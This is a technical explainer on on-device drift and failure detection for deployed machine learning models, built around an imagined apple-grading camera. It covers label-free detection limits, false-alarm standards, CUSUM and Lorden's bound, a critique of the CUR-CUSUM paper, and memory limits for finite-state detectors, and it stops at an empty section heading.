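# Detecting drift and failure in deployed machine learning models with small local monitors

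## What a monitor on the device has to decide, and with what

A machine learning model learns a rule from past examples, and people then apply that rule to data produced after training. The rule can stop working if the world that produces the data changes, a sensor wears out, or someone feeds the model misleading inputs. Drift detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to detect such changes from the data stream itself. Usually, devices send their inputs to a central server, where software compares the new distribution with the old one. A local monitor does this on the same device as the model and sends out no logs.

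In an imaginary packing plant, a camera photographs one apple per second, and a small classifier on the camera's chip marks each apple as sound or bruised. Over several months, dust and fine scratches cloud the lens. The model still returns answers at the same speed and in the same format, but more and more of them are wrong.

### What the monitor can read and keep

A monitor beside this model can read the inputs (the pixels), the internal activations (the numbers that the network's inner layers compute) and the output, which is a probability for each grade. The larger of the two probabilities is the model's confidence. The monitor almost never has the correct grade, since somebody would have to pick up the apple and look. In some other fields the correct answer does arrive, but late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts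 the wait at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

Most detectors reduce each observation to a score, a single number computed from an input or an output. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses two scores, the maximum confidence and the negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the classes. It is about 0.10 for an output of 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.69, the maximum for two classes, for an output of 0.5 and 0.5.

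Scores of this sort are popular on small devices because they require little computation beyond the model's normal prediction. *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023), which describes a drift detector for phones, rules out methods that run a second model because some phones lack the resources. It also notes that certain compressed models cannot run backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients. However, a model can be confident in a wrong prediction, so confidence is only an indirect measure of accuracy.

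*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming setting in which an algorithm processes each data point once and its memory may grow at most sublinearly with the length of the stream. Bounded memory is stricter, because the storage does not grow at all. At one image per second, the camera takes 31.5 million pictures a year. Small colour images of 224 by 224 pixels would fill about 4.7 terabytes uncompressed, and even one four-byte score per image comes to 126 megabytes. A running average needs only a single number *m*, which the detector updates with each new score *s* by the rule *m* ← *m* + 0.01(*s* − *m*) before it discards the score. The plant manager therefore cannot use the average in October to find out which apples the model misgraded in August.

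To identify abnormal behaviour, the detector also needs a baseline, a stored picture of normal behaviour. It may build the baseline from reference data, a fixed sample of normal observations collected before monitoring begins, and then freeze it, or it may keep updating it. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors on real-world data streams*, examined ten detectors that compare a window of recent data with a reference window; five keep the reference fixed and five let it slide forward. If the apple camera's reference window covers only the previous hour, the detector may miss a lens that clouds over slowly, because each hour looks like the hour before. A frozen baseline would eventually expose the haze, but it would also flag the redder apples of the next harvest. Larger windows are less sensitive to noise but delay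 the alarm, and none of the publications that Lukats and colleagues reviewed explains how to choose a size.

### Anomalies and drift

An anomaly is an observation, or a run of observations, that does not fit the normal pattern. A leaf that blows across the lens spoils one image. Steam from the weekly cleaning may spoil 600 in a row before the images return to normal. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of the data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A scratched lens causes drift because the scratch is permanent.

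The first hundred images of steam can look the same to a one-pass detector as the first hundred through a hazy lens. Only duration distinguishes them, so a detector meant for drift has to wait before raising an alarm, while one meant for single anomalies should raise it immediately.

Drift also comes at different speeds. A knock that pushes the lens out of focus causes sudden drift, while dust building up on it causes incremental drift. Lukats and colleagues use "gradual" only for a transition in which old and new patterns coexist, as variants of a virus do in a population. Some patterns recur, like day and night, and a baseline collected only in daylight will cause an alarm every evening.

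### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

Let X be the image and Y the correct grade. The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and drift can occur in either factor. P(X) changes if the orchard sends larger apples, while P(Y|X) changes if the buyer revises the definition of a bruise, because the same picture then has a different correct grade. Researchers usually call a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(Y|X) real drift; *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "data drift" and "concept drift" as other names for the same pair. The clouded lens changes both factors. It alters the images, and because haze hides small bruises, an apple that looks smooth in the picture is more likely to be bruised than before.

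A detector without labels can respond only to what happens in X. Suppose two plants, A and B, run the same model on identical apples that pass in the same order under identical cameras. At midnight, B's buyer starts accepting light bruises. Every image, activation and output is still the same in both plants, so the detector can't distinguish them. Of the next 1,000 apples, the model rejects 200 in each plant. In A, 190 of these rejections are correct, and 10 of the 800 accepted apples are badly bruised, so the model makes 20 errors and its accuracy is 98%. In B, 120 of those 190 rejected apples have only light bruises and now count as sound, so the model makes 140 errors and its accuracy falls to 86%.

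A label-free detector computes its alarm from images, activations and outputs, perhaps with some coin flips of its own. All of these have the same distribution in both plants. For every number *n*, therefore,

P(alarm within *n* apples in A) = P(alarm within *n* apples in B).

The left side is the probability of a false alarm, and the right side is the probability of catching the change. A detector that catches the change half the time also raises a false alarm half the time when nothing has changed. More memory does not help, and neither does a central server that stores every image but receives no labels.

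Garg and colleagues proved more generally that even someone who knows the full old joint distribution and the new P(X) cannot calculate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data unless an assumption about the shift determines the new P(Y|X). In their example, the inputs form two overlapping clusters, one per class, whose proportions change. The change can be explained by assuming that either P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) stayed the same. Both explanations fit the new inputs perfectly but imply different error rates for the same classifier.

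The result still allows for useful methods when the assumption holds, and the same paper proposes one. It sets a threshold on labelled data so that the share of examples scoring below it equals the known error rate. It then estimates the error rate in deployment as the share of examples there that score below the same threshold. On image and language benchmarks with artificial corruptions, re-collected test sets and new subpopulations, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. In the apple example, the method would return the same figure for both plants.

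Experiments support both halves of the argument, though the result for one half was almost guaranteed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a single-author finance preprint, includes a side experiment that pooled scores over 10,000 small photographs. With artificially corrupted pictures, the AUROC was 0.955, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. When only the labels changed, it was exactly 0.500. Solozobov altered a file of 1.37 million loans in several ways and found that four label-free measures did not change at all when only the outcomes changed. Neither study's measures read the labels or outcomes, so both null results check the code more than they test the theory. The 0.955 is the informative result and the closest to the clouded lens, but it comes from synthetic damage rather than a worn camera.

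A monitor can also raise an alarm over a change that does no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) draw two classes of points as round clouds centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the right-hand class then drops from 70% to 30%. Any decent test of P(X) will detect this change, but a classifier that cuts at zero gets about 2.3% of each class wrong, so its overall error rate stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing whether the model's error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. This is the right thing to test, but it requires at least some labels, possibly late ones. Without labels, an alarm means only that the inputs or outputs look different, and whether the model has become worse must be inferred.

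### Delay and two standards for false alarms

If a change comes after observation ν and the alarm comes at observation T, the detection delay is T − ν, the number of observations from the change to the alarm. Researchers usually average this delay over the runs with no alarm before the change. A detector can make the delay arbitrarily short by raising alarms constantly, so a reported delay means little without a limit on false alarms.

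The older limit on false alarms uses the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (2022) notes that the false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the ARL. Anytime false-alarm control is stricter because it keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level, such as 5%, however long the monitor runs.

Two example detectors show the difference. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on each image, independently of the others, so its ARL is 10,000. The second, a contrived one, tosses a coin at the start and raises an alarm on image 1 if it lands heads or on image 20,000 if it lands tails. Its ARL is 10,000.5, almost the same. The table gives each detector's probability of a false alarm by a given image when the lens is clean.

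| Detector | by image 100 | by image 1,000 | by image 10,000 | by image 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance, ARL 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Coin toss, ARL 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Anytime control at 5% | at most 5% | at most 5% | at most 5% | at most 5% |

At one image per second, a monitor with an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 images between false alarms would raise one in less than three hours on average, sending a technician to the camera several times a day. Limiting false alarms to one a year would need an ARL of about 31.5 million.

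An ARL constrains only an average, so false alarms can pile up at the beginning, as the coin-toss row shows. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) examines this weakness. Many modern detectors avoid it because they use an e-detector, a non-negative running statistic whose expected value at any stopping point is at most the expected number of observations so far. Raising an alarm when this statistic reaches *b* guarantees an ARL of at least *b* and keeps the probability of a false alarm by observation *t* at or below *t*/*b*. With *b* = 10,000, the limit at image 100 is 1%, which the constant-chance detector meets and the coin toss exceeds.

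*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) bounds the detection delay for a shift in the mean of a score whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation σ. For an ARL of A and a change that comes after a long quiet period, the delay is at most about ln(A) / I to leading order, where I is the squared shift divided by 2σ². With A = 10,000, this bound is roughly 18 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and roughly 74 for a shift of half a standard deviation. Halving the shift quadruples the bound, which is a problem when monitoring for gradual changes such as a lens that clouds slowly. Anytime control lengthens the delay further, by a term that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

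Saha and Ramdas's detectors also start without a description of normal. Haze present from the first day would therefore count as normal, and anytime control would require the detectors to stay silent with a probability of at least 95%. As a result, even when the haze arrives later, there is some chance that the alarm never comes. This makes the average delay infinite, so Saha and Ramdas instead give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

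The right standard for a device depends on what happens after an alarm. If a technician just wipes the lens and restarts the monitor, an occasional false alarm is a maintenance expense, which an ARL describes well. Anytime control is easier to defend when an alarm shuts down the line or locks a medical device.

### What leaves the device

The plant can let the camera send out more or less:

- Nothing. The monitor acts on the spot: it lights a lamp or hands the apples over to manual sorting.
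- One alarm bit, which tells the receiver that something changed and, without further detail, not what.
- A summary, such as a daily histogram of confidence scores. Twenty counts of four bytes each make 80 bytes a day.
- Full logs. For the apple camera this means about 13 gigabytes of uncompressed images a day.

*TinyMLOps* (2022) discusses the middle ground, in which a device records basic statistics locally and shares them in anonymised form, but cautions that the usefulness of these statistics depends on the application. It also suggests that a device could store measurements such as running time and energy use until it next connects to WiFi.

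*TinyMLOps* gives privacy as the reason to keep logs local. Running a model on the device means users don't have to send their data anywhere, and regular uploads for monitoring would undo that. Keeping logs local also saves bandwidth, since forty such cameras would upload more than 500 gigabytes a day, even though nothing happens on most days. A local monitor can also keep working when the connection fails, while one on a server cannot. However, if a device doesn't share its logs, they can't be compared with those from nearby devices.

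## A running sum over a predictor's errors

In 1954, E. S. Page published an alarm rule for factory inspection that stores a single number. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative. No rule with the same average run length (ARL) has a shorter worst-case delay, if the engineer knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change. People who run machine learning models rarely know what the data will look like after a change. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, 2026) therefore replaces both distributions with the errors of a model trained only on normal data.

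### Page's rule step by step

The detector starts with W = 0. For each observation it computes an increment *s* and sets

W ← max(0, W + *s*).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold *h*. The increment has to be negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Let f₀ and f₁ be the probability densities of the score before and after the change. The best increment for a score *x* is the log-likelihood ratio, *s* = ln(f₁(*x*)/f₀(*x*)), which is positive when *x* is more likely under f₁ than under f₀.

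In the apple plant, the score could be the entropy of the classifier's output, rescaled so that it follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 while the lens is clean. Suppose haze raises the mean to 1 and leaves the spread alone. The log-likelihood ratio then simplifies to *s* = *x* − 0.5, and seven images might give these values:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
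| Score *x* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Increment *s* | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

W stays at zero after the first two images, however low their scores are. A long run of low scores therefore doesn't delay a later alarm.

The haze could have begun at any earlier image, so a detector could keep a separate running total for each possible starting point. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that W is the largest of these totals. Each new image adds the same amount to every total, so a smaller total can never overtake the largest, and the detector can discard it. If the largest total falls below zero, a new starting point with a total of zero replaces it. The detector therefore needs to store only one number, but only when f₁ is known. Thin haze and thick haze have different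 f₁, and the starting points would rank differently under each, so detecting changes of unknown size requires extra memory.

Accumulating evidence matters most when the change is small. Xie and colleagues simulated a normal score whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot of the data. With *h* = 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With *h* = 1, it would have reacted sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay comes from one lucky run, since the average delay for a shift this small is in the hundreds.

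### Lorden's bound on the delay

How fast W climbs after a change depends on how different the two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference as the average log-likelihood ratio of data that come from f₁:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(*x*) ln(f₁(*x*)/f₀(*x*)) d*x*.

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, it equals the squared shift divided by 2σ², which is the quantity in Saha and Ramdas's bound. In the haze example it is 0.5, so W gains half a point per image on average.

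Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice of an alarm rule as an optimisation problem. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first minimax theory of change detection. He measured delay in the worst case, over every possible time of the change and every possible run of data before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that has just left W at zero. Among all rules with at least a given ARL, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

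ln(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀),

and the approximation improves as the ARL grows. CUSUM attains this value. Later proofs, which Xie and colleagues summarise, established that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate.

The logarithm comes from the threshold. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives *h* = ln(ARL) as sufficient to guarantee the ARL. While the lens is clean, the exponential of the summed log-likelihood ratios has an expected value of exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the sum ever climbs from zero to *h* is then at most e^(−*h*). Each return to zero starts a new attempt, so a false alarm takes at least e^*h* attempts on average, and each attempt uses at least one image.

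Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore adds little delay. Going from an ARL of 10,000 images to one false alarm a year raises the threshold from 9.2 to 17.3 and the delay only from about 18 images to about 35. Small changes still take a long time to detect. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) revisits Lorden's result for a post-change distribution that moves closer to the pre-change one as the required ARL grows.

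The formula also assumes that the increment is the true log-likelihood ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how much using another score can lengthen the delay. Let Y be that score's increment, with a negative mean on normal data and a positive mean after the change, and let ω be the positive number that makes e^(ωY) average 1 on normal data, as a true likelihood ratio would. The delay is then about ln(ARL)/I, where I is ω times the mean of Y after the change. The value of I is at most the KL divergence, and equals it only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio up to a constant and a change of scale.

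Itkin applied this to language models that begin to hallucinate, or make unsupported claims, partway through an answer. The detector uses 33 features per token (a word or piece of a word). Itkin estimated their divergence at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for an ARL of 100 tokens. A CUSUM with fitted normal densities had a delay of 41 tokens. A recurrent network trained on labelled examples had a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets it caught, but it caught fewer than a third of them. Counting the missed onsets, its delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

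According to Itkin, the main cause is that the learned score captures only 1/4.5 of the available divergence. The figure of 1.3 is doubtful, though, because it relies on the same simplified normal model that made the 41-token detector so slow, and because a formula for very large ARLs is only a rough guide at an ARL of 100.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos give a more extreme example of a wrong density. They classified simulated flight paths as normal or abnormal from the first few positions. A likelihood-ratio test that used the true equations of motion missed 0.2% of the abnormal paths. A second version, which fitted Gaussian curves to labelled prediction errors, missed 95.1%. The researchers attribute this to the errors having heavier tails than the fitted curves.

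### When the correct answers arrive

A monitor can count mistakes if somebody supplies the correct answer, or label, for every prediction. Cossu and colleagues describe the usual research setting, called test-then-train, in which each observation's label arrives before the next observation. They consider detectors that track the error rate particularly suitable for real drift, because a model makes mistakes when the right answers change. Neither the apple plant nor a consumer lender gets its labels that quickly.

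A well-known detector of this type is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004. After *t* predictions, let *p* be the share of mistakes so far and *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*t*) its standard error. DDM remembers the values *p*_min and *s*_min from the moment when *p* + *s* was lowest. It then applies two rules:

- It issues a warning when *p* + *s* ≥ *p*_min + 2*s*_min.
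- It declares drift when *p* + *s* ≥ *p*_min + 3*s*_min.

In the original design, the system stores examples from the warning onwards and retrains on them once DDM declares drift. A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't need to store these examples and can keep just four numbers.

When the buyer suddenly accepts light bruises, the model's error rate rises from 2% to 14%. If this happens after 10,000 apples, and the lowest *p* + *s* was recorded just before the change, DDM signals drift about 230 apples later. If it happens after a million apples, DDM needs about 2,300, because *p* is an average over the whole history and each new mistake changes it less as that history gets longer. The delay grows with the square root of the number of apples before the change.

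A CUSUM over the same mistakes avoids this problem. Each mistake adds ln(0.14/0.02) = 1.95 to W, and each correct grade subtracts 0.13. The KL divergence is 0.16, so at an ARL of 10,000 the delay is about 58 apples, however long the plant has been running. However, the engineer has to specify the 14% error rate in advance, which DDM doesn't require. DDM's multiples of two and three come from the convention for a single test, but DDM tests after every apple, so there is no formula for setting it to a chosen ARL.

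### CUR-CUSUM and its threshold

Some models produce errors that need no human label. A model that forecasts the next sensor reading can compare its forecast with the reading a moment later. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, can compare the copy with the original immediately. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos train such a model on normal data alone and assume that it will perform worse on data of a different kind. Their detector, CUR-CUSUM, processes each observation *y* as follows:

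1. It computes the error *e* = ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖², the squared distance between the observation and the model's output *ŷ*, and clips it to the interval from −C to C, so that one wild reading cannot trigger the alarm. C is the 95th percentile of the errors on normal validation data.
2. It computes φ = (*e* − μ)² − σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the clipped errors on normal data. These two numbers form a frozen baseline.
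3. It sets W ← max(0, W + φ − *c*). The slack *c* is half the target margin Δ, the smallest change that the engineer wants to catch reliably.
4. It raises an alarm when W reaches *h* = 2C⁴ ln(ARL)/*c*.

While the data are normal, φ averages zero and the slack pulls W down. After a change to errors with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², φ averages

Δ_A = (σ_A² − σ²) + (μ_A − μ)².

The squared deviation thus responds both to errors that become larger on average and to errors that become more erratic.

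The proof of the threshold follows the proof for Page's rule. CUR-CUSUM has no true likelihood ratio, but its increments lie in an interval of width 4C², so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of their exponential. When the increments are multiplied by *c*/(2C⁴), that average is at most 1 on normal data. The argument about repeated attempts then guarantees an ARL of at least exp(*ch*/(2C⁴)), and solving for *h* gives the formula in step 4. After a change, W rises by ν = Δ_A − *c* per observation on average, so the expected delay is at most *h*/ν plus a constant for the final overshoot.

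Let C = 1, Δ = 0.5 and the required ARL be one million. The slack is 0.25 and the threshold is 2 × 13.8/0.25, or about 110. A change exactly at the target makes W rise by 0.25 per observation. On average, the detector catches it within about 440 observations, plus at most 15 for the overshoot.

This is a large change. If normal errors average 0.2 and their spread stays the same, the average has to rise to about 0.91 to reach the target. If it only triples, to 0.6, the squared shift is 0.16, which is less than the slack, and W keeps falling back to zero. Detecting a change that small requires a smaller target, but the delay at the target grows with 1/Δ². With Δ = 0.1, the delay is about 11,000 observations, or three hours of apples.

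Much of this delay comes from a loose bound in the proof, which places the squared deviations in an interval of width 4C². A squared distance is never negative, so the clipped errors lie between 0 and C, and the interval's width is only C². With this width, the same proof gives a threshold sixteen times lower. In the example, *h* drops to 6.9 and the delay to about 28 observations, and the ARL guarantee still holds. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos describe their methods as "by no means optimal" in delay.

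### Experiments on flight paths, chaotic systems and network attacks

In the main experiment, a simulated aircraft climbs in a steady helix and switches at step 50 to an accelerating spiral. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking position and speed from noisy measurements, predicts the helix, and CUR-CUSUM monitors its errors. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos compared CUR-CUSUM with two detectors that store a window of data. Scan-B measures the distance between a recent block and several reference blocks. The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector checks how often an observation's closest neighbours lie on the other side of a possible change point. The researchers aimed for an ARL of 5,000 and ran 1,000 simulations of up to 200 steps. The table shows some of the settings.

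| Detector | Input | Alarm before the change | Average delay (steps) | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUR-CUSUM | filter errors | 0% | 20.5 | 0% |
| Scan-B, blocks of 20 | filter errors | 0% | 20.8 | 0% |
| Scan-B, blocks of 5 | filter errors | 0% | 44.5 | 3.3% |
| k-NN, window of 20, k = 5 | filter errors | 3.5% | 29.7 | 13% |
| k-NN, window of 20, k = 3 | raw positions | 0% | 30.8 | 14% |

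CUR-CUSUM clearly beats k-NN but is only a quarter of a step faster than the best version of Scan-B. It is more practical than Scan-B because it has no block size to choose, and finding the best block size requires data from after the change. It also needs less memory, since it keeps only W and a few constants, while Scan-B with blocks of 20 keeps five reference blocks (100 errors) plus the current block.

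The second experiment uses two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Chen attractors, whose equations produce irregular but deterministic paths. An LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences, learned to forecast the Lorenz system, and the data switched to the Chen system at step 100. CUR-CUSUM missed no changes and took 24.5 steps on average to detect them, with an early alarm in 2.5% of the runs. The squared deviation was useful here because the variance of the forecasting error rose sharply while its average rose only moderately.

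For network security, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos trained an autoencoder on normal traffic records from a public intrusion dataset. Each of 1,000 episodes had 50 steps of harmless traffic followed by 150 steps of a randomly chosen attack. CUR-CUSUM again missed no attacks, took 18.5 steps to detect them, and raised early alarms in 1.2% of the episodes. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos plot the competing detectors' statistics in the network and chaos experiments, and these are too noisy for a usable threshold. They give no rates or delays for those detectors, so the size of CUR-CUSUM's advantage is unknown.

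They also tested whether the autoencoder was necessary. When they fed the detector the length of the standardised traffic vector instead of the reconstruction error, it missed 99.5% of the attacks. With the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record lies from the normal average while allowing for correlations between features, it missed 33%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the model that produces the errors. The episodes are easier to detect than real intrusions, because the traffic changes from all harmless to all hostile at once, whereas a real attacker's packets usually arrive mixed with ordinary traffic.

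The reported delays are too short for the published threshold. All the experiments set the target margin to 0.8C, and with an ARL of 5,000 the formula gives *h* = 42.6C³. If the errors lie between 0 and C, a single observation can raise W by at most C² − 0.4C. W would then need more than 68 observations to climb from zero to the threshold, whatever the value of C, but the reported average delays are between 18.5 and 24.5.

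The experiments must have used a lower threshold. An appendix's mention of "data-driven threshold calibrations" and the rate of early alarms both suggest this. A detector with an ARL of 5,000 and a constant chance of a false alarm at each step would raise one in about 1% of 50-step periods and 2% of 100-step periods. The measured rates were close, at 1.2% and 2.5%, while a threshold from a worst-case proof normally produces far fewer false alarms. The experiments are good evidence for the running sum over squared deviations, but they do not test the guarantee.

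The margin of 0.8C also makes the detector's sensitivity depend on whether positions are in metres or kilometres, because C has the units of an error and the margin has the units of a squared error. If C is below 0.4, W can never rise.

The running sum needs almost no memory or computation, but the model that produces the errors needs more. The LSTM for the Lorenz system has about 51,000 weights, or roughly 200 kilobytes at four bytes each, and all the experiments ran on a desktop computer with a graphics card. If the deployed model is already a forecaster, the monitor can use its errors without running a second model. The apple classifier produces no such errors, so the camera would have to run an autoencoder as well.

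### Errors that depend on one another

The basic proof assumes that the errors are independent and identically distributed. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos relax this in an appendix, where φ only needs to average zero given the past. The ARL guarantee and the delay bound still hold under this weaker condition, though the delay bound also needs a matching condition on the drift after the change. They argue that a good forecaster will roughly satisfy the weaker condition because it has already extracted whatever was predictable. They support this only indirectly, with the detector's low error rates, and do not measure how the forecaster's errors correlate.

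The argument has a gap, because a forecaster can remove the predictable part of the next reading and still make errors whose size is predictable. Consider a vibration sensor on a machine that idles for an hour and then runs at full load for an hour. Even the best possible forecast may have small errors while the machine idles and large ones under load. φ is then positive on average throughout the loaded hour, so W climbs and the alarm goes off on a healthy machine. An autoencoder is more exposed to this problem because it handles each input separately and learns nothing about the order of inputs. The test episodes contain only 50 or 100 normal steps, too few to reveal a cycle of this length.

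Steam on the apple camera's lens has the same effect. If it raises the errors to the target for 600 images, the detector in the worked example will raise an alarm after about 440 of them, even though the lens will soon clear.

Both proofs also assume that μ and σ² are known exactly. Suppose the true average squared deviation in the worked example is 0.05 higher than the stored variance, perhaps because the engineer collected the reference data on a day with less variation than usual. This removes a fifth of the slack and lowers the guaranteed ARL from one million to about 63,000. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos leave the effect of such estimation errors to future work.

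### Changes that make prediction easier

CUR-CUSUM also detects a change only if it makes the model's errors larger or more variable. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos acknowledge in a footnote that the detector misses the change if the average error falls, or if the variance falls while the average stays the same. The clouded lens may well be such a case. Autoencoders have the most trouble with fine detail, which haze removes, so the hazy images could be easier to rebuild than the clean ones. W would then stay near zero while the classifier misgrades more and more apples.

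The footnote is not quite accurate, because Δ_A squares the shift in the mean, so a fall in the average error counts as much as a rise of the same size. With C = 1, a fall from 0.7 to 0.1 contributes 0.36, which exceeds the slack of 0.25 from the worked example and would normally set off the alarm. This is of little help in practice, because normal errors are usually small compared with C and have little room to fall. The detector can also miss some increases. If the average error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while its standard deviation shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, Δ_A is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04, so W does not tend to rise.

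A second running sum, with increment μ − *e* − *c*′ and its own slack *c*′, would catch a lasting fall in the average error. It would require storing one more number and would use some of the permitted false alarms. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos did not test a two-sided version.

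## How much memory a change detector needs

CUSUM stores its single number in a fixed number of bits. A memory of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible states, and a one-pass detector's only record of past data is its current state. A small memory can therefore limit accuracy even if the stream never ends. Mathematicians have worked out the exact limit for one very simple problem, telling two biased coins apart.

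### Two coins and a few states

Suppose that one coin lands heads with probability *p*, which is above one half, and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Somebody picks one of them at random and tosses it forever. A machine with *m* states reads each toss, moves to a state that depends only on its current state and the toss, and names a coin. In 1970 Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved that its long-run error rate cannot be lower than

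1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*m*−1)).

If *p* is 0.55, the limit is about 4.7% with 16 states and 0.2% with 32 states, which require only one more bit of memory.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) sketch the proof in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. For each state, they take the ratio of the share of time the machine spends there under one coin to the share under the other. When the states are sorted by this ratio, it grows by a factor of at most (*p*/(1 − *p*))² from one state to the next. A machine with few states therefore has no state that is strong enough evidence for one coin over the other.

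The obvious machine is a counter that moves up on heads and down on tails and cannot move past either end. The upper half of its range indicates the coin biased toward heads, and the lower half indicates the coin biased toward tails. With 16 states and *p* = 0.55, it is wrong 16.7% of the time. Hellman and Cover improved it by making the end states harder to leave. When a toss would move the counter off an end state, it moves only with a small probability δ. The counter then spends most of its time at the ends, where the evidence is strongest. As δ approaches zero, the error rate approaches the limit.

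The theorem assumes that the coin never changes, so it doesn't account for how this stickiness affects the detection delay. With δ = 0.01, the 16-state machine has an error rate of 5.3%. If somebody swaps the coins while the machine is at the wrong end for the new coin, it takes about 835 tosses on average to cross into the other half, compared with 44 for the plain counter.

Randomness saves memory because it lets a machine make a move rarely without using extra states. A deterministic machine can make a move rare only by waiting for an unusual run of tosses, and it needs extra states to track the run. For *p* = 0.55 the saving is modest, since a plain counter with 30 states also reaches 4.7%. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) showed that the saving has no limit across pairs of coins in which one lands heads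 almost every time. A device without a source of randomness can extract random bits from the data, but it then has to store them.

The theorem also requires independent tosses, known biases and a rule that never changes. Cover dropped the last condition and found a four-state machine whose error approaches zero, but its rule depends on how many tosses have occurred. A real device would have to store that count, which takes more bits as the stream gets longer.

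Finally, the limit depends on how strong the evidence from a single observation can be. If scores follow an exact normal distribution, the likelihood ratio has no upper bound, so in theory a machine with two states can make the error rate as low as desired by ignoring all but the most extreme scores. On a real camera, such scores are more likely to come from a fault than from the tail of the distribution.

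### From coins to many outcomes

A model's behaviour has far more than two outcomes. Suppose an engineer sorts the apple images into *k* = 1,000 groups that are equally common when the lens is clean. The monitor has to test whether they still are. It could count collisions, which are pairs of images from the same group. Two random images collide with probability 1/*k* if the groups are equally common, and with a higher probability otherwise.

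Let ε be the total variation distance between the new distribution and the old one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The collision probability is then at least (1 + 4ε²)/*k*. For ε = 0.25, it rises from 0.1% to at least 0.125%. For this rise to reach three standard deviations of the normal count, the monitor needs about 9*k*/(16ε⁴) comparisons, or 144,000. How many images that takes depends on how many group numbers the monitor stores:

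| Stored group numbers | Memory for them | Images needed | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous one | 10 bits | 144,000 | 40 hours |
| The latest 20 | 200 bits | 7,200 | 2 hours |
| All of them | 5,370 bits | 537 | 9 minutes |

Increasing the memory twentyfold cuts the waiting time to a twentieth. Berg and colleagues' survey gives a bound for the version that needs the least memory, a machine that compares each observation with the one before it. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this machine can estimate the collision probability to within an error of η using on the order of log(*k*/η) bits. The requirement rises to at least the order of 1/η² bits if an opponent may choose the stream.

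Memory and samples do not always trade off so smoothly. Berg and colleagues also describe a theorem by Ran Raz about learning a hidden string of *d* bits from random equations, each of which tells the learner whether the sum of some of the bits is odd or even. With fewer than *d*²/25 bits of memory, any learner needs at least 2^(*d*/25) equations. For *d* = 1,000, a learner with 125 kilobytes can store about a thousand equations and solve them. One with less than 5 kilobytes needs more than a trillion equations, which would take about 35,000 years at one per second. Because the theorem concerns learning an unknown rule, it is much more relevant to detectors that have to learn a complicated baseline on the device than to those that receive the baseline in advance.

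### Why an unknown change takes up memory

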